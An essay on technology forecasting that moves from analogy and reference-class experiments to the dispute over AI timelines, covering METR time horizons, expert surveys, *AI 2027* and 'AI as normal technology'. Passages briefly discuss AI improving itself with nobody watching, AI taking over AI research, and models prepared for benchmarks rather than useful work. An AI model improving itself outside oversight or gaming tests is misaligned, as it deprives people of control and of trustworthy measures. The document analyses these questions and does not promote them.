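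### More imagination, more wrong forecasts

A course in creative thinking might make forecasts less accurate even if it taught forecasters to escape every false assumption. For example, a cautious forecaster might have 20 ideas about the next forty years, of which 8 come true. After the course, she adds 80 wilder ideas, of which 4 come true. She has now foreseen 12 things instead of 8, but the share of her forecasts that are right has fallen from 40 percent to 12 percent. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

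Whether this is an improvement depends on what the forecasts are for. A planner who wants to avoid nasty surprises might be willing to read 100 ideas to find the 4 extra ones. An investor who must put money into one idea would do better with the original list. The original list would also score higher in most studies of old forecasts, because they count only the share that came true.

Old forecasts suggest that some forecasters had plenty of imagination but needed better reasons for choosing one idea over another. Kahn and Wiener imagined people hibernating for months and engineers mining with nuclear explosives, and those were among their worst forecasts. *Toward the Year 2018* described controlling the climate.

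The nine-dot puzzle is easier than forecasting because it has a solution, and a person who finds it can check it in seconds. Forecasters can't check their answers, and if Popper and Stanford are right about discoveries that nobody has made, it may not yet be possible to imagine some of what will happen. This makes the equivalent of Öllinger's arrows more valuable. John Pierce had one when he realised that the tones of a push-button telephone could send instructions to a distant computer. The idea took imagination, but he could test the telephone on his desk.

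## Experiments on forecasting from analogies

Forecasters seldom have anything as helpful as Öllinger's arrows, so they often look for a past case that resembles the new one. Psychologists have tested how well people find such cases, and management researchers have tested whether using them makes forecasts more accurate.

### A fortress and a tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a medical puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour, and surgeons can't operate. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in front of it, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

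Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead there, but they have mines that will explode under a large force. He splits his army into small groups, which arrive by different roads at the same time. The researchers told the students that the story might help, and 76 percent of the 47 who read it proposed rays from several directions, compared with 8 percent of the 50 who read no story. A story in which the general split up his troops for a parade helped less, and 49 percent of the students who read it found the solution.

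Students seldom applied the fortress story to the puzzle without a hint. In another experiment, 27 students memorised the story and two irrelevant ones for what seemed to be a memory test. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might help with the puzzle, and 11 of the 12 solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint, three found at least part of the solution, and two of those three said they had not thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well.

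These groups were small, but Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint made a clear difference. According to Pedone's (2001) summary of Gick and Holyoak's work, about 10 percent of people solve the puzzle unaided, about 30 percent solve it after reading the story, and roughly another 50 percent solve it once they get the hint.

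People are much less likely to use an earlier case when it comes from another field and looks different on the surface (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989). This could easily mislead someone forecasting the housework robot. The electrification of factories may be one of the more useful cases, since owners had to rearrange their buildings to benefit from motors, and householders may have to rearrange their kitchens. But a forecaster may think of computers first, because a robot looks more like a computer than a belt-driven factory, and most people carry a computer in their pocket. Psychologists use the term availability heuristic for judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

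Even a good analogy can narrow people's thinking, as examples do in experiments on fixation. Students who read the fortress story proposed an average of 1.2 other solutions, while those who read no story proposed 2.1. In the first group, 2 percent suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 28 percent in the second.

People can also carry over a bad solution. In a third experiment, the students had to work out for themselves what the general should do, and 24 of the 45 suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another. Ten of those 24 then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with three of the other 21. Spreading them out would fail, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. The researchers had asked for every idea, including ones the students later rejected, so some students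 may have known it wouldn't work.

### Churchill Hall

Details irrelevant to a decision can also affect which past case people reason from. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich had students read about an aggressive country threatening a small democracy, and asked what the United States should do. One version contained reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees in railway boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. The other contained reminders of the Vietnam War, such as refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during much of that war. Students who read the first version favoured stronger intervention.

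A journalist could unintentionally do something similar with the housework robot. A photograph of it beside a Macintosh would remind readers of forty years of rapid progress. If the photograph showed it beside a 1980s dishwasher, they might expect only small improvements, such as a slightly quieter model every few years, even though the robot would wash saucepans just as well in either case.

### Listing several cases

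One way to rely less on whatever comes to mind first is to make people list more than one case. Green, in *Structured analogies in forecasting*, describes a procedure for this:

1. An expert lists as many past cases like the new one as they can.
2. The expert rates how similar each case is to the new one.
3. The expert matches the outcome of each case with one of the possible outcomes of the new one.
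4. An administrator uses these answers to work out the forecast.

The last step matters because an expert who dislikes the result can't quietly adjust it.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested the procedure on eight conflicts in which experts had to predict what the parties would decide. Experts using unaided judgment were right 32 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time. Letting the experts collaborate did not help.

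Accuracy rose to 60 percent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Using several analogies may not have caused the improvement, because the researchers could not assign experience to experts at random. Those who had lived through a similar dispute and could easily name another may have known more about such disputes, or had an easier one to forecast. An expert who struggles to think of a second case might therefore gain nothing from inventing one.

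The test also concerned conflicts, not technology. Thousands of pay disputes have occurred, for example, and they usually end within months in one of a few familiar ways, so an expert can see many of them from beginning to end. Hardly anybody has worked on even two technologies from their first year to their fortieth, so the kind of experience associated with 60 percent accuracy is almost impossible to get for forty-year forecasts.

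### A textbook and nineteen films

The terms "inside view" and "outside view" came from research on planning. Dan Lovallo, a business professor, says in the McKinsey interview *How to take the ‘outside view’* that he and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined them in about 1993. LessWrong's *inside outside view* instead credits Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky. The inside view means forecasting from the details of the case at hand, such as a list of tasks and how long each should take.

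*The outside view*, an online chapter on business decisions, retells Kahneman's favourite example, which was his own failure. He was on a team that expected to finish writing a school textbook in about two years. Kahneman asked a colleague who knew about such projects how similar teams had done. The colleague, who had just estimated about two years himself, said that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished the book in eight years.

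The colleague, like the students who had memorised the fortress story, knew the relevant cases but did not use them until somebody asked. A forecaster may therefore improve a good deal by asking what happened to similar projects. But *The Outside View isn’t magic* points out that planning suits this method almost perfectly. Most people have plenty of finished projects to compare with a new one, and their estimates are usually too optimistic because they imagine everything going well. Long-range technology forecasts have no obvious comparison group.

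Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, compared using a few analogies the decision maker already knew with using a wider set, called a reference class. Their first test concerned private equity, the buying of stakes in companies that are not on the stock market. They found that the reference class produced better results than the few familiar analogies.

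McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes such an exercise at one firm. The investors first forecast the return on a current investment from the bottom up, going through each step needed to meet its targets, and their median forecast was about 50 percent. They then filled in a table comparing the investment with categories of similar ones. Their forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments, which must therefore have returned less than 25 percent. A gap that large suggests that the investors were too optimistic, but it doesn't prove it, since this investment may have been unusually good.

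The second test had known answers. The researchers forecast the box-office revenue of 19 films that had opened widely in cinemas. Ordinary filmgoers read a short summary of each film's plot, stars and other features, and rated how similar it was to earlier films. The forecast was a weighted average,

forecast = (s₁R₁ + s₂R₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

where R is the revenue of an earlier film and s is its similarity rating. Suppose that a new comedy about a dog gets a rating of 8 for similarity to a film that made $40 million, and 2 for similarity to one that made $140 million. The forecast is (8 × 40 + 2 × 140) / 10, or $60 million. If the studio used only the film its executives remembered best, it would probably forecast $140 million.

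*Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) reports that these forecasts were on average twice as accurate as those based on expert opinion and standard regression, a statistical method that predicts revenue from facts such as the budget. They were especially good at identifying films that would earn little. The filmgoers needed no knowledge of the film business, because they supplied only the similarity ratings that the formula used to calculate the forecasts.

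Other accounts claim a bigger improvement. McKinsey Quarterly says that the correct reference class can reduce errors by 70 percent. In the McKinsey interview, Lovallo says that his average error was 25 percent using similarity ratings and information such as the budget, while the head of a film studio put his own at 100 percent. But the studio head's example was a film he expected to make $100 million that instead made $50 million or $150 million, an error of 50 percent of his forecast. Reducing the error from 50 percent to 25 makes forecasts twice as accurate, which agrees with the more modest claim.

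The studio head usually used one analogy and never more than two. Lovallo offered to forecast his next set of films and charge only if the forecasts helped. The studio head refused because he would be in the job for only a few years and did not want "evidence out there that I should've done something different."

### New inventions and old cases

Lovallo claims that even a completely new product has a reference class if people describe it abstractly enough. His example is the CT scanner, which the music company EMI brought to market in the 1970s despite having little experience selling medical equipment. Lovallo would have compared EMI with other newcomers to the field and given it a low chance of success. Established firms such as Siemens did overtake EMI, which lost money and left the market.

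Lovallo chose this comparison after he knew the result, so it does not test his method. It also shows that one invention can need two forecasts, one for the firm and one for the technology. EMI failed, but its CT scanner succeeded, and the inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, won a Nobel Prize. A reference class of inexperienced firms would have predicted EMI's losses quite well, but it could not have predicted how many hospitals would own a CT scanner forty years later.

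In the same interview, Tim Koller, a McKinsey partner, discusses a forecast that self-driving technology would raise carmakers' profits from one or two thousand dollars per car to $30,000. He recommends looking at how all the car industry's innovations over the last forty years affected profits. He expects the effect to be much smaller, because competitors usually copied the innovations quickly. Koller also argues from the past forty years of change, but his argument makes a startling forecast less believable because he looks at cars and profits instead of computers and speed.

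Lovallo also wants everyone involved to agree on the cases before they see the results. Otherwise a manager who dislikes the answer can keep asking for different cases until they lead to a better answer.

### Railways and rockets

In the 1960s, NASA funded an unusually thorough attempt to forecast the effects of a new technology from those of an old one. The historian Bruce Mazlish edited the results in *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965). Launius explains in *The Railroad and the Space Program Revisited* (2014) that the contributors wanted to understand how government had encouraged private investment in infrastructure for the public good. They studied particular episodes in American railway history and tried to infer a possible effect of space travel from each effect of the railways.

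Mazlish drew general lessons from the comparison, not a timetable for space travel, such as that a major invention helps some places and damages others, that its effects change as it develops, and that they depend on the country's habits and institutions. He thought historical analogy could be a useful way to study the effects of inventions if historians worked it out in detail and took the differences seriously, but he did not see it as proof of what would happen.

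He also concluded that no single invention is likely to determine the course of an economy. This fits the work of one contributor, the economic historian Robert Fogel, who had calculated that the United States of 1890 would have been only a few percent poorer without railways, because canals, rivers and wagons could have carried much of the freight. So the contributors had to question the usual story about the railways before they could apply it to rockets. People who draw analogies from computing seldom question the usual story about computers, though economists still disagree about how much computers have raised productivity.

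Mazlish's caution was sensible. Railways created towns along their routes, but spaceflight has created none between the earth and the moon. The most valuable things in space so far have probably been satellites for communication, navigation and weather forecasting, which are more like the telegraph than a train. Launius later returned to the method for NASA in *Historical Analogs for the Stimulation of Space Commerce* (2014), using several historical cases instead of only the railways.

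### Five cases for the housework robot

Nobody has tested structured analogies on forty-year technology forecasts, but an example shows how the procedure would work. Suppose a company starts selling a useful housework robot in 2026, and forecasters want to predict the state of the technology in 2066. They would agree on five past cases and record the state of each one forty years after a chosen starting point.

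| Case | Starting point | Forty years later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Macintosh, 1984 | Chips still improving and finding new uses | Kept advancing |
| Aviation | Boeing 707, 1958 | Many more passengers, but no faster | Levelled off |
| Nuclear power | First large American power station, 1957 | Dearer than people had hoped, with few new American plants | Fell short |
| Electrification | First central power stations, 1882 | About half of factory power, and still spreading | Kept advancing |
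| Antibiotics | First patients given penicillin, early 1940s | Routine treatment, but few new types | Levelled off |

Next, the forecasters match these outcomes with possible futures for the robot. If it keeps advancing, it will do all the housework in an ordinary home by 2066. If it levels off, many homes will have one that can fold laundry but not clean a bath. If it falls short, hardly anyone will have one.

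Each forecaster then rates how similar each of the five cases is to the robot, from 0 to 10. The ratings here are illustrative. The programmer thinks the robot's software matters most, the mechanical engineer thinks of heavy moving parts, and the safety inspector worries about accidents and regulation. The administrator calculates the chance of an outcome for each forecaster by adding the ratings of the cases that ended that way and dividing by the total of all five ratings. The programmer rates computing 9 and electrification 6, and the five ratings total 20. Computing and electrification are the cases that kept advancing, so the programmer's ratings give a (9 + 6) / 20, or 75 percent, chance that the robot will too.

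| | Equal ratings | Programmer | Mechanical engineer | Safety inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Aviation | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Nuclear power | 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Electrification | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Antibiotics | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Keeps advancing** | 40% | 75% | 35% | 20% |
| **Levels off** | 40% | 20% | 45% | 40% |
| **Falls short** | 20% | 5% | 20% | 40% |

The forecasters agree about every historical fact in the first table, yet their probabilities for a robot that does all the housework range from 20 to 75 percent. If the administrator used only each person's most similar case, the programmer would predict success, the engineer a plateau and the inspector failure. Arguing only from the Macintosh amounts to giving computing a 10 and everything else a zero, which puts the chance of success at 100 percent.

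The starting dates matter as much as the ratings. The table starts aviation with the Boeing 707, but a robot that has just gone on sale may be more like the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903. Forty years later, in 1943, aeroplanes were still getting faster, so aviation would count as a technology that kept advancing. The engineer's chance of success would then rise from 35 to 75 percent, the same as the programmer's, without any change in the ratings.

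All five cases are also famous, so the list leaves out technologies that never came into wide use. Suppose the forecasters add the Picturephone, the passenger airship and the supersonic airliner, and count all three as failures. If all eight cases are rated equally, the chance of success drops from 40 to 25 percent, because only two of them kept advancing, and the chance of failure rises from 20 to 50 percent. The forecasters could keep adding failures, but they would have to decide how many forgotten inventions to include, and nobody has a complete list of those.

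## The argument in the dispute about AI

Both sides of the dispute about AI argue from past technology. People who expect rapid change usually point to computer chips, and people who expect slow change point to electricity. They mostly agree about the history but disagree about which part of it AI will repeat.

### Two camps and three questions

Fisher and Severini divide the people in this dispute into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Transformationalists think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across many kinds of task, is coming and will change society profoundly. Skeptics doubt this. Each view has a strong and a weak version.

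The strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1983 that people could be surer of the change than of the technical process that would cause it, and he called that process "not important". G. Harry Stine had reasoned similarly about whatever would replace the rocket. Nick Bostrom holds the weaker view that the change is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible.

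Weak sceptics such as Theodore Modis make long-range forecasts but fit a different curve. Strong sceptics doubt that such forecasts are worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

Fisher and Severini think three questions divide the camps:

1. Can anyone build an intelligence that isn't biological, and could people tell if they had?
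2. What stretch of time is suitable for predicting technology?
3. Will technology keep growing exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate?

They treat the third question as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. Growth speeds up if new ideas arrive faster than new obstacles, and slows down if obstacles arrive faster. They cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity halves about every thirteen years. Over forty years it would halve just over three times, so a field would need more than eight times as much research to keep improving at the same rate. Anyone who expects the next forty years to match the last forty should explain who will do the extra research, and transformationalists say that machines will do it.

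Fisher and Severini's main claim is that science can't settle any of the three questions, so the dispute is mostly about philosophy and history rather than technology. One piece of their evidence is weak. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, as saying that the difference between optimists and pessimists is one of mood, and that he is "mildly depressed" himself. But he was talking about whether AI will be good or bad, a question Fisher and Severini set aside.

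Fisher and Severini make a better point about surveys. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on polls of experts, who expected human-level AI by about mid-century. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those experts had absorbed the same arguments. In one of the polls, only 31 percent of those invited replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised. If the experts were extending the history of computer chips, anyone who cites both the polls and that history is counting the same evidence twice.

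Fisher and Severini say a transformationalist has to believe that history follows much the same pattern over very long periods and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This fairly describes Kurzweil, but one of the most detailed recent arguments for rapid change doesn't require either belief.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine everything that happened in science, technology and politics between 1925 and 2025 compressed into ten years. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Scientists discover nuclear fission and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.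 His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only a day to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

If people had sped up too, nothing would have changed, because they would have had just as much time to think between events. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which the century still takes a hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

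The exercise shows that very fast change would be dangerous even if every invention were familiar, but it can't show that such change is coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the century from 1925 only to measure how much change they have in mind. That change took a hundred years, so it is hardly evidence that the same amount could fit into ten. They know this and argue for the speed separately, in four steps.

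1. The research effort of human beings grows by about 4 percent a year.
2. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the hardware for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these allow 10 × 2.5, or 25, times as many AI researchers each year. That is growth of 2,400 percent, or 600 times the human rate.
3. Extra research brings diminishing returns, because people make the easy discoveries first and large numbers of researchers get in each other's way. After allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow 600-fold in ten years to produce a century of progress. This means nearly doubling every year.
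4. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows only fivefold a year once it has caught up with human research. That is still about ten-million-fold in ten years.

They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. This depends on AI first matching human researchers, which they thought fairly likely within ten or twenty years of 2025. It doesn't depend on a law of history, or on a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software ever faster. They give such a loop roughly even odds and expect it to level off eventually. They also accept Bloom's finding that ideas are getting harder to find, which Fisher and Severini count against the transformationalists. The calculation already includes these diminishing returns, and they think there would be enough machine researchers to overcome them.

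The weakest step is the assumption that more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Suppose engineers spend six months of a project thinking and four waiting for test results. If AI reduced the thinking time to zero, the project would still take four months instead of ten, which is only two and a half times as fast. To go ten times as fast, the engineers would also have to cut the waiting to one month.

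MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million. But if the waiting can't be shortened, no amount of extra thinking will be enough. They reply that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years working out which experiments are worth doing, and could replace some experiments with simulations. They add that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science might supply a century's worth even if medicine stood still.

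Fisher and Severini describe research by Acemoglu and colleagues that suggests the opposite, that a slow industry holds back all the industries that depend on it. For example, after a century of progress in mathematics but none in motors, the housework robot still could not wash the dishes, even if average progress across the two fields were high.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do expect progress in robots, and here they argue from past trends in the usual way. The price of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while the total installed has grown more than 100,000-fold. The price fell by roughly 27 percent with each of about seventeen doublings in the total installed. They suggest that general-purpose robots could follow a similar path. If so, manufacturers that had built a thousand robots would have to build a hundred million to get the same fall in price. This could make robots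 cheap, but it wouldn't give them the skill to clean a bath, and MacAskill and Moorhouse write that today's robots are about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person".

### AI as the new electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can control, and they reject treating it as a separate and possibly superintelligent species. The word does not mean small, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

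Their argument rests on the number of steps between an invention and its effects. Narayanan describes these steps in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides published by the World Bank. The first step is the invention of a method, such as a language model. Companies then turn the method into products, such as a program that helps people write code. A few people try the products, and much later other people and organisations change how they work. He says there is a big gap between models and products, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

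The history of factories fits this well. Owners who bought electric motors gained little until they rearranged their buildings, and a firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every form, meeting and approval may gain little too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

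Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review this debate for the research institute RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked it. The researchers point out that the comparison with electricity has limits, because software can reach users almost instantly. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. But that figure doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because opening an account is more like buying an electric motor than rebuilding the factory around it.

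It matters more whether anything holds AI back the way shafts and belts held back electric power. Sarma and colleagues list possible obstacles, including regulatory approval, legal liability, the effort of reorganising a company and public opposition. These vary greatly from job to job. A hospital may need years to approve a diagnostic system, whereas a freelance translator can start using AI immediately, without a new building. The comparison with electricity therefore seems strong for hospitals and weak for translators, and a single forecast for the whole economy hides this difference.

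Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reject the comparison. In April 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves very quickly. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and then become so capable that present arguments about what it can't do will no longer matter. Electric motors could not design better motors or plan new factories. If AI can design better AI and plan new factories, the forty years that electrification took may be no guide to how long AI will take.

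Narayanan and Kapoor answer this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, arguing that benefits and risks arise when people put AI to use, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. For example, an AI that designs an excellent drug still can't grant itself a licence to sell it. Their opponents could reply that governments might grant licences faster if they feared falling behind another country. This disagreement is about people and institutions, so better knowledge of AI models would not settle it.

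The forum post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it doesn't follow that AI belongs with earlier technologies. This seems right, because a technology that will eventually transform everything and one that won't can look the same in their first few years, just as an exponential looks like the start of an S-curve. Slow adoption so far is therefore only weak evidence for either side.

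Another post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, questions whether the two sides differ as much as they appear to. According to the post, Narayanan's comments suggest that AGI-like systems could emerge over a few decades and replace people in much of their work. If so, even the Industrial Revolution would be too mild a comparison. When machines replaced physical labor, people could still sell their mental labor, but it isn't clear what they could sell if AI replaced that too.

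Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who expect AGI to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress, an expectation they compare to alchemy. This is a fair criticism of some transformationalists, but not of MacAskill and Moorhouse, who worry because institutions would stay slow while technology sped up.

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The *AI 2027* group still thinks that the next decade could bring superintelligence and even swarms of machines that collect the sun's energy, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic growth. But both groups agree that AI could matter as much to the economy as the internet while still failing at some routine tasks. They also agree that nobody has solved the problem of making AI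 reliably do what people intend, so AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own. They can agree on other precautions without first deciding whether AI resembles electricity. They want developers to be open about their work, independent auditors to check it, and governments to prevent AI from improving itself with nobody watching.

### Seven years of task lengths

Electrification and the century from 1925 both provide decades of history, but the measurements that people now cite most often in this dispute go back only to 2019. They come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems and estimates the length of the tasks they can complete.

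METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It gives the same tasks to a model and finds the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. It may finish them in minutes, so the hour describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works.

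METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The measured rate of growth depends on the starting date. The horizon doubled about every 207 days (seven months) from 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days when METR counted only from 2024. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the doubling time in between, at 4 to 4.5 months.

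The table projects each rate over four years, starting from a task that takes a person five hours and assuming a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings in four years | Growth | The five-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 7 | about 130-fold | four months of work |
| 4 months | 12 | about 4,000-fold | ten years of work |
| 89 days | 16 | about 87,000-fold | over 200 years of work |

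At the slowest rate of progress, an AI system in four years could do a project that now takes one person about three months. At the fastest, it could do one that takes a large department several years. Both estimates come from the same organisation's measurements of the same thing.

The trend since 2024 is more recent, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it rests on only about two years of data. By the error formula for trend extrapolation, when a forecast looks four years ahead from two years of data, a wrong estimate of the rate contributes twice as much error as new shocks do. The two errors are equal in a forty-year projection of chips from forty years of data, so the METR trend is no safer in this respect, even though it is extended only four years.

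In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and it reported the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only as at least 16 hours. It did not consider its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust either. The measurements therefore became hard to interpret just as people most wanted to know whether the faster trend was continuing, because the tasks could not reliably distinguish a model with a true horizon of 20 hours from one with a true horizon of 100.

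A forecaster who wants a long record has to use a measure other than AI's ability to do work, such as computing power or crop yields. METR measures something much closer to that ability, but its record is too short to show which rate of improvement will last. Most of its tasks are also done on a computer, so the trend gives no reason to expect robots that can do physical chores such as changing a duvet cover.

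Extending any of these trends is also difficult because people act on forecasts. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore as saying that Moore's law became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies knew the expected rate and spent whatever they needed to keep up with it. Fisher and Severini similarly argue that if AGI ever becomes inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The argument from past change may therefore help to bring about the change it predicts, at least where more money and effort can remove the obstacles, which they could not have done for the faster-than-light travel in Stine's forecast.

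### How the forecasters have done

Nobody can yet score AGI forecasts as Albright scored Kahn and Wiener's, because there is no agreed arrival date to compare them with. Sarma and colleagues describe an older analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive. It found that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the forecast.

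More recent forecasts have changed quickly. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50 percent chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2060. In a similar survey a year later, it was 2047. A 13-year shift in one year suggests that one of these estimates, and perhaps both, was not very well founded. The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. When respondents to the second survey were asked about the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the median was 2116.

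The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of experts, published a newer set of answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. Together, the experts' two answers imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, though panel medians don't combine exactly.

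Experts have been too cautious on short-range questions that can already be checked. The institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The *AI 2027* team erred in the other direction. They compared their scenario with what had happened and found that events had moved more slowly. Sarma and colleagues note that by late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030.

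Both results can be right. The panel's forecasts of test scores were too low, while *AI 2027* describes a chain of events that includes what companies and governments do. A forecaster could easily be too pessimistic about the next test scores and too optimistic about the events expected to follow. Neither error shows that 2050 is too late or that 2030 is too early, since someone who forecasts test scores well may not forecast AGI well.

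The same record helps test Fisher and Severini's claim that the dispute is mostly not technical. Their January 2025 paper described several sceptical arguments about technology, including that AI might manage only "easy" tasks with clear right answers, and that models trained on text from other models would get stuck repeating themselves. Since then, METR's time horizons have grown from about an hour to at least 16 hours. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the best score rose from about 8 percent for OpenAI's o1 to 37 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro by early 2026. By February 2026, another Google system had scored about 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to defeat memorisation.

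These measured results make an early plateau much less plausible, though they don't refute every version of the sceptical arguments, because the tests are still weighted towards tasks with clear answers. Kokotajlo also changed his estimate without, as far as anyone knows, changing his philosophy of history. So the dispute has been more technical than Fisher and Severini allowed.

Sarma and colleagues report that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI. In one tournament, superforecasters and experts on AI risk argued for months and still disagreed. No test score could have settled their disagreement about how quickly institutions adapt, or about whether a century of earlier inventions is a fair comparison.

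### Test scores and ordinary work

Much of the confusion comes from treating a test score as a forecast about society. Sarma and colleagues separate three events: an AI system with a given ability exists, people use it widely, and it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different events.

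A score may not even establish the first event. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, researchers hid one of the answer options and found that GPT-4 guessed the missing words 57 percent of the time, so it may have seen some of the questions during training. Companies also compete on these tests, which gives them a reason to prepare their models for the tests instead of for useful work.

The results of studies of people at work are more mixed than the scores. In an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks that suited it, but did substantially worse on tasks that didn't. In a METR trial, AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 19 percent slower. The programmers believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster, so surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them may be unreliable. In Denmark, economists found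 that AI had almost no effect on the labour market up to early 2024.

All of these studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may well give better results. The link between scores and work is hard to test because companies replace each model before researchers have measured its effect.

Both sides can also explain why large economic effects were missing from the early figures. Sceptics say that AI is less useful than its scores suggest, while defenders say that electricity was also slow to raise productivity. Sarma and colleagues put that delay at two to four decades for American factories. A similar delay for AI, counted from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, would put the large gains between about 2042 and 2062. The comparison therefore doesn't support a forecast of a transformed economy by 2030. Defenders of that forecast would need to explain how AI could spread far faster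 than electricity did.

Sarma and colleagues suggest some nearer events that should make people reconsider a slow forecast, such as AI systems finishing several-week software projects without help, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders can test for the first if somebody builds long enough tasks. The second is harder to test for because the best evidence is in the internal records of the AI companies, which have an interest in how fast their progress appears.
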